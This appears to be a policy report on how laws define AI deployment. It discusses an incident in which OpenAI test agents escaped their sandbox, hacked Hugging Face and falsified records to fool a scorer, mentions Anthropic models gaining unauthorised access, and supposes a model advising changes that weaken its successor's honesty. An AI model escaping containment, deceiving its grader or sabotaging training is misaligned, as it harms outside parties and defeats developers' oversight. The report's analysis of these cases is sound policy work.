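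OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

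Wijk and colleagues could say little about these warnings, because OpenAI limited their investigation to 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Jackson and Ford object that a company with so much at stake should not decide who investigates it and what they see.

### Whether OpenAI had deployed the models

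Under California's SB 53, OpenAI had not deployed the research model, because it had not made the model available to a third party. The agents gained access to a third party's systems, but this did not make the model available to that party. OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the test ran without the public version's safeguards.

Whether this was internal deployment is less clear. Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed once it is available exclusively within the company, which arguably covers the research model. Kwon and Casper also require the model to be doing work that generates value, and they don't seem to count the useful information a test produces about the model.

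OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability, a rating Sol already had. The company launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, which is clearly large-scale. But OpenAI could say that an evaluation is not a deployment, however many agents it involves.

This distinction seems to have affected how closely OpenAI watched its agents. According to an OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company carefully monitored agents working internally on Codex, its coding platform, but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. An agent fixing a bug for an engineer could therefore have had more supervision than an agent with its safeguards off that was trying to hack software.

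OpenAI also changed how it described the research model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it described the model as a prototype "not intended for release". The change could matter under the EU AI Act, which covers a model more clearly if its developer plans to sell it.

| Definition | Did the research model count as deployed? | Reason |
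|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment (Stix and colleagues) | Arguably | It was available only within OpenAI |
| Internal deployment (Kwon and Casper) | Probably not | It was taking a test, not doing useful work |
| "Deploy" in SB 53 | No | No third party had access to it |
| "Use it extensively internally" in SB 53 | Unclear | There were many agents, but a test may not be "use" |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Pre-release testing is exempt, except in real-world conditions |
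| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unclear | It covers some internal agents but does not define deployment |

### Why California did not require a report

California's duty to report a "critical safety incident" applies whether or not the developer has released the model, so OpenAI could not have avoided it just by calling the activity a test. The definition in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

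- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- There is a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

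State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definition makes the reason fairly clear. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody had died or suffered a bodily injury. The attack also resembled two kinds of catastrophic risk in the act: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the harm was far below the scale the act requires for a catastrophe.

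The strongest argument for requiring a report is that the agents were deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify records of their actions because they expected the scorer to check the records. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

The exception for evaluations would probably not have covered this. It applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, such as one that gives a model the chance to disable its monitor to see whether it does, whereas ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking. However, fooling an automated scorer is not clearly the same as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", and it would be hard to show that such small falsifications materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

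According to Booth, the California and New York laws require disclosure only when an incident risks a catastrophe of that size. California sets a lower threshold for a loss of control, where a single injury is enough. But the lower threshold may not matter much for hacking, since even a serious break-in rarely injures anyone directly.

SB 53's definition used to be broader. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists, among the amendments, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version New York's legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. (The final act does not take effect until January 2027, so it could not have applied in July anyway.)

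One argument for a high reporting threshold is that the state could otherwise receive more reports than it can use. California's Attorney General says that OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if most of those cases were minor, the state would still want to know about them, because repeated small failures are evidence that a larger one is possible. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, concludes that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

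### The same incident under EU rules

The EU's Code of Practice fits this incident better, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is injured. Its examples include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Signatories must make an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, a signatory, linked its model to the incident on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

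The EU AI Act itself is harder to apply, because its definition of a serious incident depends on the harm done. It is debatable whether stolen credentials and copied code count as serious property damage.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Coverage is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some of the private evaluation data on Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had already released Sol, and the European Commission treats different versions from one large pretraining run as the same model. OpenAI would therefore have trouble arguing that Sol was outside the Act just because these agents were taking a test with reduced safeguards.

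OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, so the Commission did not have to establish that a report was required. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers the Hugging Face attack a serious incident under the Act.

### The California lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Both are general laws that do not depend on whether a company has deployed a model.

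California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on how OpenAI develops and tests models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during training and experiments. He argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it could have known was faulty. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

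In the deception claim, Bonta says OpenAI promised the public secure sandboxes and robust monitoring while breaking its own policies and ignoring signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

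The two sides also seem to disagree about who discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity itself, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI's version is right, its monitoring worked better than Bonta alleges, but still caught the activity about a week too late to stop the break-in.

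OpenAI's timeline helps Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable. The company has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because a public nuisance normally has to affect a considerable number of people and the main victim was one company. Bonta answers that OpenAI's unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

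Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, but an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

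### Purpose and effect

The Hugging Face attack was a test if it is classified by what OpenAI was trying to do, but a real attack if it is classified by what the agents did. The two methods give the same result while a sandbox works, because a contained agent can do little to outsiders, but different results once the agent gets out.

Anthropic has had similar incidents. In April 2026 it disclosed that a version of Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which it discovered when the model emailed a researcher. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that entered another organisation's real systems was also supposed to be taking a test.

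Companies use sandboxes to contain agents doing real work as well as agents being tested. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment after finding that the model had left its sandbox. A rule that treated everything in a sandbox as development would therefore exempt some internal use.

One solution would be to count an agent as deployed as soon as it affects anything outside the sandbox, but a company cannot put deployment safeguards in place at that moment if it has not noticed the escape. By this definition, OpenAI's agents were deployed from 8 July at the latest, but OpenAI did not know until at least 19 July. Anthropic took about seven months to find out about Opus 4.6's escape.

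A rule based on effects is therefore more useful for reporting incidents and compensating victims than for preventing harm. To prevent harm, a rule has to apply before the test starts, when nobody knows whether the sandbox will contain the agents. It could depend on how capable the model is, what the sandbox connects to, and how quickly staff could stop the agents. These factors would have indicated the danger better than the fact that OpenAI was running an evaluation.

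According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once did contract work for OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She pointed out that OpenAI's environment was never fully sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

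### The case for testing with fewer safeguards

AI companies have a good reason to resist treating tests as deployments. They have to turn off a model's refusals to find out what it can do. If such tests triggered all the duties of a public release, companies might test less, or test only versions unlikely to reveal anything alarming.

Stricter containment could also lead a company to underestimate what a model can do. Some tests require an agent to install software or look something up, and an agent with no connections might do worse than it would in the hands of a real attacker. OpenAI says it designed its controls to balance security against usefulness.

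But these arguments do not justify weak safeguards around the test, and OpenAI has since adopted stricter isolation and monitoring while continuing to test for dangerous capabilities. Such safeguards may still make some tests slower or less realistic. Even the best available containment may not be enough, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that people need to prepare for that possibility.

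Reporting rules could also discourage openness. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Cotra has argued separately that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to bring in investigators. A legal duty to report would make it harder for companies to keep incidents quiet, but if the duty began only once a company discovered an incident, it could reward companies for not looking hard.

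## Is a model deployed if it only gives advice?

A model that only gives advice is deployed under almost every definition, because deployment depends on who can use the model, not on whether it can act. A chatbot with no tools, for example, is deployed once customers can ask it questions. But several laws regulate an AI tool lightly, or not at all, if a human makes the final decision, so it matters how much the human is really deciding.

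Suppose a hospital model reads patients' records and ranks the 40 people waiting in the emergency department. The ranking is only advice, and the doctor may see the patients in any order. If the model wrongly ranks a man having a heart attack 31st and the doctor works down the list, the man could wait for hours. The doctor would not have decided that he should wait, and might not have opened his record.

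### Being in use is not the same as deciding

The hospital's model is in use from the day doctors start getting the list. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes software that produces recommendations. Colorado's new law on automated decisions covers output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

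How much the doctor relies on the list can affect the duties of the hospital and its supplier. For example, the supplier might argue that the rules for automated decisions don't apply because a doctor is always in charge. That could be a good argument for an exemption from those rules, but the model would still count as deployed.

### Four legal tests of influence

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve".

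In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Cloisters, *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*).

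The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores for others to use.

Under the ruling, the same score could be a "decision" when one bank follows it almost automatically and only information when another bank investigates each applicant, and the supplier may not know how each bank uses it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, so a case with weaker evidence of reliance could be decided differently.

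The EU AI Act has its own test for AI systems on its high-risk list. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four kinds of system that can qualify:

- one that performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting job applications into a standard format
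- one that improves the result of work a human has already completed
- one that detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- one that does preparatory work for an assessment.

According to Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say the conditions should be "interpreted narrowly" and together with the requirement not to materially influence the outcome. This limits the term "preparatory", which could otherwise cover any recommendation, since recommendations come before decisions. The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow them.

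Colorado uses almost the same phrase. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a law that applies when automated output "materially influences" such a decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new test may be easier to meet, because the output only has to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor.

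ZwillGen reads the new test as somewhat narrower than the old one, because the output must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This seems the better reading, since the 2024 law could cover output that was merely capable of changing a decision, while the new one may require evidence of what the human would have done without it. It could be hard to disprove an employer's claim that it would have rejected an applicant anyway.

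Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it, it faced possible delay from a legal challenge by xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and from the state attorney general's unfinished rules, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

Under US medical law, whether software that gives advice is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can check the advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation. The review is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily"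 on the software, a phrase quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A doctor who sees only one option has less to compare it with, but one well-explained recommendation may still be easier to check than five unexplained ones.

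### The patient ranking under each test

The emergency ranking would probably come under all four sets of rules, but for different reasons.

| Test | What matters | Result for the emergency ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether a human makes a real decision | Restricted if doctors nearly always follow the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether a listed system materially influences decisions | High-risk, because emergency triage is on the list and the model profiles patients |
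| Colorado's 2026 law | Whether the output actually affects an important decision | Probably covered if the order changes a patient's access to care |
| US clinical software exemption | Whether the doctor can check the advice and need not rely on it | Probably not exempt, because emergency decisions are urgent |

Under the AI Act, the supplier could not avoid the high-risk duties by calling the ranking preparatory, because the Article 6(3) exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover listed systems that profile people. Profiling includes evaluating people's health from personal data. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

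Some of these answers could change if the hospital instead used the model to rank people for routine appointments. Routine appointments are not emergency triage, so the system might not be on the AI Act's list, however closely the staff followed it. It would also have a better chance of the US exemption. Time-critical use is one factor that can bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, and a doctor arranging next month's appointments has time to check the reasons for each ranking.

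The AI Act and the US exemption depend largely on what the developer intends the software to do, so a developer can apply them before anyone uses it. The GDPR and Colorado tests depend more on what happens in practice. A supplier could intend its patient ranking as a second opinion, but a short-staffed hospital might simply treat patients in that order.

### How often people follow wrong advice

A human check protects patients only if the human notices when the model is wrong. Two experiments with doctors suggest that they often don't.

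*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

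In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others. The errors lowered accuracy even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

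These were small studies without real patients, and the error rates were probably much higher than a hospital would accept from a tool. This could skew the results in either direction. Doctors might be more careful when a patient's life is at stake, but they might also check a tool's advice less once it has been right 500 times in a row.

Following a model's advice is also often sensible. If a model prioritizes patients better than a tired doctor does, the doctor could make the queue worse by repeatedly overruling it. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that the human check has failed. A hospital would learn more by measuring how often doctors catch the model's mistakes, perhaps by adding known errors to a simulated queue.

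### Advice about weapons

Rules on dangerous capabilities can apply to a model that only gives advice. California's SB 53 counts a model's expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a possible catastrophic risk, even though a human has to make or release the weapon.

A doctor is supposed to correct the model's mistakes, but someone building a weapon wants its advice to work. Leaving the final step to that person does not make the advice any safer, so an exemption for human decisions would defeat the purpose of the rule.

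These rules instead depend on how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Meta's two risk levels also depend on how much the model helps.

A developer can estimate this kind of influence before release by giving the same task to people with and without the model, whereas a regulator applying the GDPR or Colorado test might have to wait until someone follows the advice. The result depends on who is tested and what other tools they have. A model may add little for a trained biologist but a lot for a student, and it may help people who already use other AI models less than people who have only a search engine.

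SB 53 is less consistent about cyberattacks. It counts an attack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight", but has no similar category for a model that tells a human hacker what to do at each step. The hacker's involvement could exclude the attack from the definition of catastrophic risk, even if the model planned nearly all of it. OpenAI's policy handles this better because its cybersecurity threshold includes finding flaws useful in an attack, whoever uses them.

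### Advice about the next model

An AI company can also take advice from its own model. Suppose a researcher asks the company's newest model how to make the next training run cheaper. The model recommends removing a set of examples that teach models to admit mistakes. The researcher agrees because the set looks redundant, and the next model is worse at admitting mistakes.

The model that gave the advice might have been trying to weaken its successor or might just have been wrong. Either way, it did not use tools or break out of a sandbox, and in the company's records, this would look like a researcher making an ordinary decision about data.

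The model is internally deployed even under Kwon and Casper's stricter definition, because it is doing useful work. Whether any safeguards follow depends on the policy or law:

- OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement takes advice into account, because it measures how much a model helps researchers. But securing the weights, the safeguard listed at the High level, would not improve the advice, and OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra would not necessarily cover a conversation in which the model used no tools.
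- Anthropic's reporting rule for "fully autonomous research" would not cover a model whose every suggestion needs a researcher's approval, even if the researchers approve everything. Anthropic would still have to report on the model if it determined that the risk was well beyond what an earlier report covered.
- Google DeepMind's safety cases for internal use could cover advice, but not from a model below the critical levels for AI research or one that only a small team uses.
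- One conversation would not count as the "extensive" internal use that calls for a review in California and New York, though it could affect a model that millions of people later use.
- Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice would describe this kind of use in the Model Report, but usually only once the model reaches the market.

The influence tests in the GDPR and Colorado's law don't help here because they concern decisions about individual people. Article 6(3) of the AI Act doesn't help either, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

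Anthropic's recommendation to the industry on sabotage comes closest to describing the danger, because it concerns AI systems that are "highly relied on". But it applies only to systems that also have extensive access and some capacity to act alone, and a model trusted for its advice may have neither.

A company would find it hard to trace this kind of influence unless it recorded which training decisions came from a model's advice. It could then have another researcher or an unrelated model review the important decisions. These reviews would slow research, and reviewing every suggestion would remove much of the benefit of asking the model. A reasonable compromise might be to review only changes to safety training, oversight systems and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe.

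### Military decision support

US policy on autonomous weapons depends heavily on who selects the target. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets "selected by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A missile that steers itself after launch can therefore be semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from its operator.

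A model that recommends targets does not fit well into either category. If it proposes 100 targets in an hour and an officer approves them all, the officer has an average of 36 seconds for each. Officially, a human selected every target, but the officer may have had time only to look for obvious mistakes.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which arguably includes software that only recommends targets for someone else to attack. Such software could influence an attack more than a missile's guidance system does and still fall outside the directive.

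The Arms Control Association criticised the revised directive for again not explaining "appropriate levels of human judgment". A flexible standard has some advantages, because a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has much less time than staff planning an attack for the following week. But it also makes it hard to show that a particular check was too quick. Other military policies still apply to advisory software, including the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI.

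At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on doctors give this concern some support, although they did not test soldiers or decisions made under fire. Armies want these tools partly for their speed, so requiring a long review of each target would make the tools less useful to them.

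In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement covered only that decision and did not specify how much a leader could rely on AI advice when making it.

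President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations. The second description is narrower, since choosing one target might be a military decision without being a major operation.

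China's account of the meeting was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither this report nor Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account mentions an agreement on military decisions. The leaders may still have reached one privately, but according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it would work.

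As Bessent described it, the agreement would probably rule out a major attack that an AI system launched on its own, but an officer who approved every target on a model's list would still count as "involved".

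## What do export controls regulate instead of deployment?

US export controls regulate transfers. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it is sending, who will receive it, where they are, and what they will use it for, not on whether it has deployed a model. A company that keeps a dangerous model on American servers and lets only American staff use it may never need a licence, however heavily they use it.

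This follows from the controls' purpose. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were meant to stop certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, was trying to protect national security against rival governments, not to make American companies test their models, so it would be unfair to call the lack of safety tests a failure.

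### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations cover goods, software and information. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports something if it ships or transmits it out of the United States "in any manner", with or without a sale. Copying a file from a server in Texas to one in Dublin is therefore an export, even if the same company owns both servers.

If a company releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat that as an export, called a "deemed export". Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen through a conversation, or when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the information. Giving someone a password that lets them read controlled files can count too.

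Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, briefings and site visits as ways to make a deemed export. An engineer who sketches a controlled design on a whiteboard for a colleague on a work visa may have exported it. The export counts as going to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the colleague was born in China but later became a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada. US citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons.

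Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Letting a foreign employee in California run a compiled program is therefore not an export, but emailing the same program to an office abroad would be.

Many exports do not need a licence. The company has to check whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, and whether the destination, the recipient or the intended use creates a licence requirement.

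### "Development", "production" and "use"

The regulations do define "development", but not to determine when a duty begins. They use the word, along with "production" and "use", mainly to specify which information about an item is controlled. The bureau's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* gives these meanings:

- "Development" covers all stages before serial production, such as design, design research, and building and testing prototypes.
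- "Production" covers all production stages, such as manufacture, integration, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
- "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

These definitions work well for a jet engine because engineers design it, a factory builds it and an airline uses it, usually years apart. The government can control information about how to make the engine without controlling its operating manual.

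The definitions of "development" and "production" are much harder to apply to an AI model than to physical goods. Pretraining could be development, because it turns a design into a working prototype, or production, because it makes the thing the company will sell. Testing could also be either, because both definitions include it. The start of serial production does not mark the end of a model's development, because anyone with the weights can copy the file.

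Updates are also hard to classify. Under the regulations, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. If further training modifies a model's design, every checkpoint is a new item, and a company that updates its model every week never finishes developing it. If further training is only maintenance, it counts as use. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before its training was over, so the model could have been in development, production and use at the same time.

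This has caused little trouble so far because the bureau has controlled AI mainly through chips, which companies do design, manufacture and operate in separate stages. It would matter more if the bureau tried to control information about how to train a model.

### Advanced chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and unlike a file, a chip has to be physically shipped. The 2022 controls covered these chips and some of the equipment for making them. In 2023, the bureau extended the controls to more countries. It also began to require licences for exports to companies headquartered in China even when the chips were going to another country, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy them through a foreign subsidiary.

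The rules have since become looser in some ways and stricter in others. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption against licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. The bureau now considers these applications case by case if they meet certain conditions.

In November 2026, the bureau added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This exemption lets American AI companies keep building data centres in those countries, regardless of which models they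 run there.

### Renting chips through the cloud

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent access to them over the internet. A Chinese developer, for example, could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them. In January 2026, the bureau did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

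The bureau had tried to address part of this problem through older end-use rules. In May 2025 it issued guidance on AI models trained for companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Under the guidance, a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider if it knows the provider will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that already has the chips may need a licence before it starts such training. An American who helps with the training may also need one, even without exporting anything.

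This is one of the few places where US export policy addresses training itself. But it depends on someone knowing what the model is for, and a general-purpose model may not have a single purpose. The same model could write advertisements for a shop and analyse satellite images for an army. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't ignore obvious signs, but a customer training a chatbot may not give any.

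Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau require licences for remote access to controlled items as well as for exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It was still a bill in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would only allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse, not require them to (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

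The bureau then acted without a new remote-access law. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Formally, the bureau still regulates the transfer of the chips.

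The rule also applies if the data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese AI company. The chips haven't moved, but the regulations can treat a change in use as a transfer within the country, so the data centre would need a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these would take roughly ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. The rule therefore covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model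 in a reasonable time. A customer could perhaps stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, but training one large model that way would be harder.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. A data centre could therefore rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for recommending shoes without needing a licence, but it would need one if the retailer used them to train a chatbot.

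Enforcement will be difficult because suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

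### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau added model weights to the Commerce Control List as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and models. The bureau reasoned that weights are the most valuable part of a model to steal, because its design and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

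The AI diffusion rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A company would have needed a licence to send them to anyone in any country, unless an exception applied. When reviewing an application, the government would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule also covered some weights produced abroad, through a provision that lets the United States control certain foreign products made with American technology.

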